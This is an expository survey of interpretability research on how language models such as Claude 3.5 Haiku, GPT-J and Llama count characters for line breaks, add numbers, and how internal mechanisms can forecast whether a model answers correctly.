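Long texts don't dilute this total as they did the bracket counter's average, because each new token's attention weight comes out of the newline's share and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. But the newline's share runs out after 1/α tokens, and the head can't count beyond that. With α = 0.1, the limit would be ten tokens.

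Haiku counts the characters in a line using several heads that start counting at different distances from the newline. They make a rough estimate by assuming about four characters per token, then adjust it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer explain 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97 per cent.

Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. Their weights rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the heads attend to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. Before the rotation, the similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. After it, the similarity between each count and that slightly larger width is close to 1. A random head from the same layer shows almost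 no such pattern. The same rotation works at every width, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each one.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, while a second head's changes most between 10 and 20 and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all these distances. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there must be others. This prediction is a success for the account, though it concerns the model's parts rather than its answers.

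Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the expected next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, which amounts to a simple rule:

break the line if the next word's length > characters left

For the aluminum prompt, 9 is greater than 8, so the line breaks.

### Interventions and the simple rule

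To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that contain it from an early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline but changed little elsewhere.

They also changed the count itself. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

new value = old value − average for 42 + average for c

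They did this in three early layers and made a matching change at the previous word. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered whether Haiku broke the line. Changing the two-dimensional estimate of characters left also altered the probability of a newline. So the model depends on both quantities, as the account describes.

The researchers then applied the flat boundary to real text and got an AUC of 0.91. As in the parenthesis forecasts, this is the chance that the boundary ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't. Some of the remaining error comes from the rule and some from Haiku's mistakes about the next word.

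An AUC of 0.91 is good for such a simple rule, but it measures agreement with the right answers rather than with Haiku's answers. These can differ, as with the GPT-2 name circuit, so a forecaster also needs to know whether the rule makes the same mistakes as Haiku.

### A pair of characters that disrupts the count

The counting method depends on heads finding the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues studied these heads on a wider range of text, including git diffs, which list changes to code. In diffs, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. Diffs use "@@" as a separator, so it may make sense to start counting there.

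The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such function, and kept the line length the same. The heads attended to "@@" as well as the earlier newline, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

Any strange characters might have had this effect, so they tried 180 different pairs in the same positions. Most pairs changed the newline's original probability of 0.79 only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. Pairs that repeated one character disrupted the prediction no more than mixed pairs. A few pairs disrupted it much more than the rest, and most of these were associated with code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The disruption also tended to be greater when the counting heads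 attended more to a pair.

Inserting "@@" could change Haiku's answers about text length as well as its line breaks. When the researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter, and the text after the "@@" was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option. This is what one would expect if Haiku starts counting at the "@@".

Knowing the algorithm would not have been enough to predict this failure, because nothing in "count the characters since the last newline" suggests that "@@" matters. The researchers found "@@" by watching the heads on other data. From the account, they knew which heads to watch and why diverting their attention might affect the line break. With the bracket counter, by contrast, someone who knew only the algorithm could have worked out that long lists would cause trouble.

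Predicting how "@@" will affect a line break requires knowing which line's count it restarts, as well as that it can restart one. Restarting the count in the current line would make that line seem emptier, which favours writing the word, while restarting it in a finished line would make the line width seem smaller, which favours a break.

The link between attention and damage doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can only measure how much a pair distracts the heads in a prompt by running the model on that prompt, which also gives them the model's answer. To forecast the answer, they would need to learn from other texts which pairs distract the heads, as they did for "@@". The test of 180 pairs also used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such pairs would cause errors in other prompts.

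### Changing widths and uncertain words

Each text in the main data set had a single line width, but a real document may contain several, as when an email includes a narrower quotation. Haiku then has to combine the widths of earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how it does this, but they suggest that it might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

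These possibilities lead to different predictions. Suppose a text has six lines of 60 characters followed by two of 40, and the next word would end at character 50. If Haiku uses the longest line, it will estimate a width of 60 and write the word. If it uses an average in which each line counts half as much as the one after it, it will estimate about 45 and break the line. The account gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

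Even a text wrapped at a single width can leave that width uncertain. The first two lines of the aluminum prompt have 49 and 47 characters, and given the words that follow them, the width could be anything from 49 to 52. "Aluminum" would fit if the width were 51 or 52. Haiku's probability of 0.79 may partly reflect this uncertainty, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its counts.

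The explanation also doesn't cover words made of several tokens. Suppose eight characters are left and the next word has twelve, split into tokens of five and seven. If Haiku considered only the first token, it would start a word that doesn't fit. The researchers think the model must have another mechanism for such words, but they could not identify it.

The account is also incomplete when several next words are plausible. Suppose that, without a line limit, Haiku would give "aluminum" a probability of 60 per cent and "tin" 40 per cent, and only "tin" fits. A sensible method would move the 60 per cent to the newline. To see if Haiku does this, the researchers compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two sets were too different for this explanation to work. The simple rule is therefore most useful when one word is clearly expected,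 and it can't determine how likely a break is when both long and short words are plausible.

### Line breaking in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models correctly predicted 12 to 20 per cent of the newlines, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for Gemma 2. T-Tech suggests that the difference depends more on the training data than on size. A Pythia model with 410 million weights reached 64 per cent, while the largest GPT-2, which has more than three times as many, reached 20 per cent.

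The better models also represented the character count as a curve, but the curve usually needed only about three dimensions. None of the models represented the count most clearly in the first two layers, where Haiku does most of its counting. Someone who assumed that these models work like Haiku would have correctly predicted the curve but expected it in the wrong layers.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where it estimates how many tokens remain before a target. The model uses it to write sentences of a set length, end DNA sequences in the right place and format tables. A weakness found in one of these tasks would therefore be worth looking for in the others.

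*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) confirmed by ablation that line breaking depends on the curve in a smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights. Across widths up to 300, the model missed the right place to break by 13.5 characters on average. The errors were larger in wide texts and with few earlier lines to learn from. The account of Haiku gives some reason to expect trouble with wide texts, because Haiku's features become less precise at high counts. But long lines are also rarer in training data, so someone who knew nothing about the curve might have predicted the same thing.

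Todd and colleagues then used the account to improve the model. They trained it to bring its internal counts closer to a perfect helix, without correcting its outputs. The training texts were at most 150 characters wide, but the average error across widths up to 300 fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct newlines reduced the error to 4.6.

This seems to show that a cleaner count makes the model better at breaking lines, but most of the improvement must have depended on other changes that the training made. When the researchers copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Someone who knew only about the curve would probably have expected a much larger drop.

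## How language models add two numbers

A language model's method for addition may not fit in one sentence, as the bracket counter and Haiku's line-break rule do. The small networks that learned modular addition used a few waves, but they learned only that task. A language model learns addition from ordinary text and may end up with many partial rules instead of one procedure. Researchers have given three main accounts of what it learns.

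### Neurons that respond to patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each number is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. The circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance when everything outside it was fixed at its average value.

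In each of these MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) were enough to get the answers right. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others activate when a number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or when the two numbers are equal. Each neuron raises the logits of many numbers a little, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

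The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. When they disabled all the neurons matched to one pattern, accuracy on prompts with that pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The pattern labels therefore give some indication of which prompts a neuron helps with. But the labels are loose. A neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap with a pattern to count as a match, so one labelled "first number is even" may not respond when the first number is 226.

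### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 and Llama3.1-8B 98.0. In all three, the vector for a number a is roughly a weighted combination of

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

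The first term places the numbers along a line, and the others place them on four circles. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. The line and the circle with period 100 show roughly how large the number is.

In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, which later layers convert into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the role of the helix for a by changing a in the prompt and then restoring the original a inside the model. Restoring the model's original vector for a raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, while restoring only the nine-term helix raised it by up to 7.21.

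The circles seem to protect the model from small errors. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions along a straight line fitted to GPT-J's numbers, they got under 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the method the Clock, after the algorithm in the small networks, but could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. That step matters for prediction because, in the small Pizza networks, it made the signals weak for certain pairs of numbers. The helix also explains Llama's sums less well than GPT-J's, so Llama may use other methods too.

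### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph contains parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On another, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". A further path estimates the size of the sum more precisely.

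The numbers ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and the closest to the estimate of 92 is 95. The tens digit comes out right without carrying a 1 because the estimate is within five of the true sum. An estimate of 88 would have been closer to 85, which has the wrong tens digit.

The model needs the feature for the pair 6 and 9 because a single step can't recognise a sum. A feature's input is the total of what each number contributes, so

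input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature that is active when its input is above zero can't simply represent "the sum is 5", because if it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Haiku avoids this problem by memorising pairs of digits, much as children memorise addition tables.

The researchers tested the account by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path intact. The paths are therefore largely separate, but the account doesn't reliably predict the exact answer after an intervention.

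When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Someone who relied on this explanation to predict Haiku's mistakes would have expected the wrong kinds.

### Sums without a plus sign

All these features came from prompts that contain a plus sign. If the feature for 6 and 9 helps to add them, it should also be active in texts without a written sum where the next digit depends on that addition. This prediction is a harder test than trying new pairs of numbers in the same prompt because it covers a different kind of input.

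Anthropic's researchers found such additions in ordinary texts that activated the feature. In one, a citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the year comes next. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In another, a table of astronomical measurements, an observation starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Haiku predicts that this one will end at minute 45.

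They then replaced the feature in the citation with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the label implies. This experiment is better evidence than the examples alone, because the researchers had found those texts by looking for where the feature was active. The feature may be inactive in other texts that require the same addition. The account also doesn't explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for a sum, which a forecaster would need to know.

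*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reuse more systematically with questions about months, weekdays and hours. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places round that circle, as a modular addition network would.

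The researchers copied the internal representation of the sum from "6+8=" into questions about months, expecting the answer "February". The model gave that answer about as often as it normally answers months questions correctly. When they copied the representation from a months question into a plain sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, over 60 per cent of the time, and it never answered with a month.

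These experiments also help to locate the model's mistakes. Llama often gets questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. Yet in 63 per cent of the interventions on wrongly answered questions, the copied value contained the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Someone who knew about these two steps would expect more errors when the sum is above 12, and most errors on shorter intervals do involve going past the end of a cycle. But someone who knew nothing about the model might expect the same. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

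The format of a problem can affect a model's accuracy even when the same neurons are involved. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A common set of neurons was important in all three formats, but accuracy varied widely, which a list of those neurons would not have revealed. The smallest model got 21 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 48 per cent in words and 73 per cent in code.

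When a model failed on a problem written in symbols but solved it in another format, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of these additions and subtractions. They conclude that the circuit is the same in both runs and that the failures come from how active its neurons are. However, some of the copied values came from late layers, where the answer is already present, so the intervention may have just supplied the answer. The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than their locations did. Only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons in the largest model matched the same patterns in all three formats.

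### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues say that models add without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models use one. Much of this disagreement disappears when we look at what the neurons do together. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Neurons with a given period also write to the circle with that period. Disabling all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling every other neuron in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

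A neuron that is active when the sum is odd thus fits both accounts. It follows one of the simple patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and it contributes to the helix's circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as we would expect under either account.

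Haiku's paths are consistent with this account, since the last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10 and the rough size to the line and the circles with longer periods. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, but between layer types, with MLPs estimating the size and attention layers computing properties such as whether the sum is even. In GPT-J, MLPs perform most of both computations.

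The match is incomplete because some of Haiku's features respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, which a few waves can't describe. A model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a related task, points out that rough rules and exact computation can coexist in the same model.

### What wrong answers look like

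A common mistake in school arithmetic is forgetting to carry, which turns 36 + 59 into 85. Under the Haiku account, the model could also answer 85, but because its size estimate was too low. An estimate that is too high can make the answer 10 too large. In both cases the last digit can still be right. If the last-digit path fails instead, the answer should be only a few units off.

The helix account suggests which of these mistakes is more likely. Suppose the model scores possible answers as the small Clock networks do, by comparing each answer's position on each circle with the true sum's. The table gives the cosines for 36 + 59 and their totals, with every circle weighted equally.

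| Period | 95 (right) | 96 | 100 | 85 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.12 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 4 |

An answer off by 10 scores almost as high as the right one, while an answer off by 1 scores much lower. The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the model has to use the line for that. Real models don't weight the circles equally, but the table shows why errors of 10 should be common.

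Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry. If so, the answers that were 10 too low should have come especially often from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but they did not. The researchers then found that GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

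The helix account therefore explains the form of the mistakes well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark arrived at this explanation after seeing the mistakes. Some of GPT-J's wrong answers were not numbers, which none of the accounts would predict.

### Which sums go wrong

Predicting which sums a model will get wrong is harder. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that Llama3-8B fails when too few of its neurons match a prompt. They compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower for the wrong ones, but calculating this total requires running the model on the prompt to get each neuron's activity.

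The main problem with predicting a model that uses many partial rules is that the labels on its neurons don't include how strongly each one responds to a particular pair of numbers. The result depends on these strengths, because there are thousands of neurons and each favours many answers. A forecaster can therefore expect the model to make errors of 10 without knowing whether it will make one on 36 + 59. A rule like "attend more to larger numbers, and copy" is easier to use for prediction because someone can follow it step by step for any input.

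A partial rule is more useful for prediction when researchers know where it stops working. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B write numbers one digit at a time from the left, so they write the first digit of a sum before the digits that could carry into it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that the models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, which forces a carry and makes the first digit 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits, and a model that ignores those has to guess between 3 and 4.

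Baeumel and colleagues calculate that such a model would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

because two digits can have 19 different sums and only one of them, 9, forces a guess. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent and Mistral 94.6. However, the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, when in fact 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. With random digits, the rule predicts

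0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

This is still close to Mistral's score, but Gemma seems to do better than guessing.

A test with five sets of 100 sums is more convincing. Both models had trouble with the first digit of the answer in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, and did well in the other three. One of the difficult sets contains sums such as 246 + 155, where a carry passes through the middle digit, and the other contains sums such as 256 + 142, which have no carry. If carries were the only difficulty, the sums without a carry would have been easy.

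The rule also predicts that adding more numbers will be harder. With four numbers, the carry from the last digits can be as large as 3, so the first digit is also uncertain when, for example, the middle digits add up to 7, 8, 17 or 18. Baeumel and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the rule predicts. The rule describes only one weakness in how the models add, but we can use it to identify difficult sums before running the model.

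### Longer numbers

The three main accounts cover only small numbers. The Haiku and helix studies used numbers up to 99, and Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to about 1,000. Even within this range, GPT-J's representation of numbers has a sharp break at 100, so its two-digit helix may explain little of how it adds three-digit numbers. Llama has no single token for numbers above 999, so it would have to combine results from several tokens to add them.

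A rough estimate and the last digit aren't enough to determine a long sum. For 36 + 59, the last digit and an estimate within five of the true sum are enough. For two 20-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within five, so nearly every digit would have to be right. A model with only these two paths should therefore fail on long numbers. It would need something like the separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds that *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports. Intervening on one of these circuits mostly changed only the corresponding digit.

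Larger models become less accurate on long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. This agrees with the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because any method with a small chance of error at each digit would also do worse on longer numbers.

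*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, assuming that a model adds in the same way at every length. The formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. One possible reason is that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt made Pro follow a fixed procedure, splitting the numbers into digits and writing out each step, the formula fitted Pro as well. Writing out the steps may itself have made the errors more regular, so this isn't proof that Pro switches algorithms. If it does, a forecaster would need to know which algorithm it will use for a given sum as well as how each one works.

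## Forecasting when a language model will answer correctly

Even if we know one of a model's algorithms, we may not know whether the model will use it on a particular input. One way to find out is to run the model on that input and examine its internal activations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. They found the internal variable that carries the solution on familiar prompts, then predicted that the model would answer a new prompt correctly if it still computed that variable.

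This is weaker than predicting from the algorithm alone, which was possible for the bracket counter. The forecaster has to run the model first and can then predict only whether its answer is right. The method is still useful because it doesn't require the correct answer, which people often don't have when they ask a language model a question.

### Two checks on a price

In one of the tasks, Llama has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. With bounds of $5 and $10 and an item at $7, the right answer is "yes", because 5 < 7 and 7 < 10. Earlier research on another model had found that it makes the two comparisons separately:

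answer = "yes" if (lower bound < price) and (price < upper bound), otherwise "no"

Huang and colleagues looked for these checks inside Llama using interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run to another. Suppose the main prompt asks about a $3 item with bounds of $5 and $10. The item fails the lower-bound check and passes the upper-bound check, so the answer is "no". A second prompt asks about a $2 item with bounds of $1 and $4, which passes both checks. If the experimenter copies the result of the lower-bound check from the second run into the main run, both checks pass and Llama should answer "yes". A "yes" would suggest that the copied value holds the result of the check and not just a price, because neither $2 nor $3 lies between $5 and $10.

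The result of a check seldom sits in one neuron. Distributed alignment search looks for it along any directions in the model's internal state:

new state = old state − QᵀQ × old state + QᵀQ × state from the other prompt

The rows of Q are the chosen directions, and QᵀQ × state is the part of a state that lies along them. The swap replaces that part and leaves the rest unchanged. A program adjusts Q on about 10,000 pairs of prompts until Llama's answers after the swap match the two-check rule's predictions. In Llama, the lower-bound check appeared in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price.

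### Testing whether a new prompt uses them

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, applies the same swap to new prompts. It copies the variable from the new run into k familiar prompts that Llama answers correctly, and counts how often the result is what the algorithm predicts:

score = (1/k) × number of familiar prompts that give the predicted answer after the swap

Suppose someone writes the price question with typos and Llama answers "no". If Llama followed the rule, at least one check must have failed. Copying the failed check into familiar prompts that normally get a "yes" should change their answers to "no". If the answers all stay "yes", the "no" on the new prompt came from something other than the two checks, and the forecaster should expect it to be wrong.

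The method can miss an error inside a check. If Llama wrongly computes that 5 < 7 is false, the answers to the familiar prompts will still change to "no", and the wrong answer will get a high score. Huang and colleagues assume that most errors on changed prompts happen because the model departs from its usual procedure, and how well this assumption holds depends on the task.

The researchers also noticed that Llama may answer "no" as soon as the lower-bound check fails, without checking the upper bound. In that case, a missing upper-bound result is not a sign that the answer will be wrong.

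Counterfactual simulation is slow because each new prompt requires k more runs. Value probing avoids these runs by training a linear classifier to read the variable's value, here "pass" or "fail", from the directions that the alignment search found. The classifier's confidence on a new prompt is the forecast, so a value about halfway between "pass" and "fail" is a warning that the model may answer incorrectly.

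### Ten changes to familiar prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older kinds of forecast. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. The other uses a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The probe usually reads the model's state at the last token of the prompt, regardless of what that state does.

They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the same measure as in the line-break test. Here it is the chance that the method scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Always predicting success, a strong forecast for the max networks, gets only 0.5, no better than guessing, because it gives every answer the same score.

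Besides the price task, they used the name task from GPT-2 small, questions about which country a city is in, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the fifth task, a system prompt instructs Llama to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, and an answer counts as correct if it doesn't reveal which book a passage comes from.

On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation was the best method only for names (0.999) and cities (0.924). The last-token probe did better on prices (0.955 versus 0.907) and Harry Potter, and confidence did better on MMLU.

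The researchers then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task the same but lowered Llama's accuracy. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods. The table shows one setting for each task and uses the best of several versions of the confidence score.

| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
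|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: both worked examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: an extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded instructions | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The price probe shows most clearly the risk of choosing a method by its score on familiar prompts. It had the highest score on those prompts, 0.955, but a new currency sign lowered its score to 0.627 and made it nearly useless. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared many places in the model. They could predict correctness from a large number of these places on familiar prompts but from only a few on changed prompts, and intervening at most of those few changed the answer.

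In another series of tests, confidence predicted correctness less well as prompts became stranger. Prompts in the city task included two worked examples before the question. When both examples used Vietnamese cities, Llama was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation each had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With cities from Suriname, Llama's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the AUC-ROC of confidence fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

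The near-perfect result for Chinese names needs careful interpretation. Only the names, taken from a list of ancient poets, were Chinese, and the sentence around them stayed in English. The end of the prompt also changed, from "The non-repeated name in the sentence is" to "Answer:", which could disrupt a probe of the last token for reasons unrelated to the names. The variable in this task records whether the right name came first or second in the sentence, and Huang and colleagues allow its expected value to come from either the new prompt or Llama's answer to it. Working out the value from the prompt already solves the problem, so there is something left to forecast only when the value comes from Llama's answer.

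### Partly known mechanisms

A variable can affect a model's answer but be a poor predictor of whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that changed Llama's answers almost exactly as the algorithm predicted but were weak predictors of correctness. They think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. To be useful for forecasting, a variable has to lie at or after the step that tends to fail.

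This is probably why the method gains so little on MMLU. Its questions range from international law to abstract algebra, and the only known mechanism they all share is the last step, in which the model represents the position of its chosen option and then writes the matching letter. A model that has got the algebra wrong and settled on option B will still represent that position clearly and write "B". Counterfactual simulation can detect confusion about which option to name, but not a mistake in the algebra. On familiar questions it scored 0.785, against 0.810 for confidence. It scored higher than confidence when the researchers added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A", a change that may well interfere with choosing an option.

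The method therefore works best on tasks where people need it least. A few lines of code can check whether 7 lies between 5 and 10, so nobody needs to look inside a language model to learn whether it answered correctly. A forecast would be valuable for a hard exam question, but there the known part of the mechanism covers only a small part of the model's computation. Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge already helps, and they suggest uses between these extremes. People who build benchmarks could use the scores to decide which answers to check by hand. In medical records, a model could write references to structured source data, and the method could check the step that produces them.

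### Olympiad problems

The 2026 competition *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to much harder questions. It asked participants to predict whether a model that had correctly solved an olympiad problem would also solve changed versions of it. Unlike Huang and colleagues' task, it requires predictions about inputs the forecaster hasn't run the model on. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it as one of 16 official competitions (NeurIPS, 2026).

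The organisers planned a set of 180 problems, half of them never published, and wrote short programs that solve them. One problem concerns a triangle whose sides are 'input1', 'input2' and 'input3'. Its program calculates the answer for any suitable lengths, so the organisers can produce as many versions as they like. They also reword problems, rename variables, add irrelevant facts or typos, move the same mathematics into another setting, and insert or remove premises so that no solution exists. Such changes can affect even strong models. In the organisers' examples, rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, and adding typos to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent.

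The labels depend on the most damaging kind of change:

drop = largest value of (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the changed versions)

A solution counts as robust if the drop is at most 10 percentage points and as spurious if it is at least 25. The organisers leave out the cases in between.

They tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. A probe of the problem's last token was right 58.4 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error were about 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe's lead over guessing is slight and may not exist at all. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), one of the competing teams, found in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that the probe averaged 50.1 per cent across layers. The probe's higher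 figure came from picking the best layer after seeing the scores, and a fairer way of choosing the layer gave 55.2 per cent.

Submissions closed in the autumn. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists a workshop for 11 December 2026. By 5 December the organisers had not published a final ranking. So far, the report by Ishraq and colleagues is the most detailed evidence of how the task went.

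### Predicting robustness from difficulty

Ishraq and colleagues found that among the four smaller models, two models' labels for the same problem agreed in all 20 pairs they could compare. Robustness seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model, so they tried to predict it from the problem's difficulty. They measured how many tokens one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote while solving each of 497 olympiad problems, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of that number from a model's internal state as it read the problem. Their rule was to predict that easier problems are robust.

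| Test | Same forecast for every problem | Length of the problem's text | Difficulty probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published examples, small models (34) | 18 right | 24 right | 28 right |
| Hidden test, small models (14) | 9 right | – | 10 right |
| Hidden test, all models (21) | 12 right | 12 right | 14 right |

The constant forecast used a single value for all of a model's problems, though that value could differ between models. The probe's lead on the published examples is less convincing than it looks, because the team had used those examples to decide that an easier problem should mean a robust case. The probe gained one case on one hidden test and two on the other. It could not have gained many more on the larger test, since 11 of the 21 cases concerned gpt-oss-120b, which was too large for the team to load, so their forecasts for those cases ignored the problem. The team had also learned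 each model's share of robust cases by submitting constant answers to the leaderboard, and someone auditing a new model would have no leaderboard to use.

The rule then failed on MATH, an older collection of competition questions. Harder problems there tended to be the robust ones, and the probe's AUC fell to 0.35. The team attributes most of this to how the problems were changed. Many MATH labels depended on moving a problem into another setting, and the organisers had done this to 88 per cent of the easiest problems but only 45 per cent of the hardest. The original pattern returned on 39 problems without this change, although the team chose that subset after seeing the reversal.

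Among changes to olympiad problems, adding a premise that contradicts the rest most often decided the label. This estimate rests on only seven problems, but other tests make it plausible. The team gave one model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, competition problems with contradictions inserted. The model pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44 per cent of them. So the labels largely reflect whether a model notices an impossible premise.

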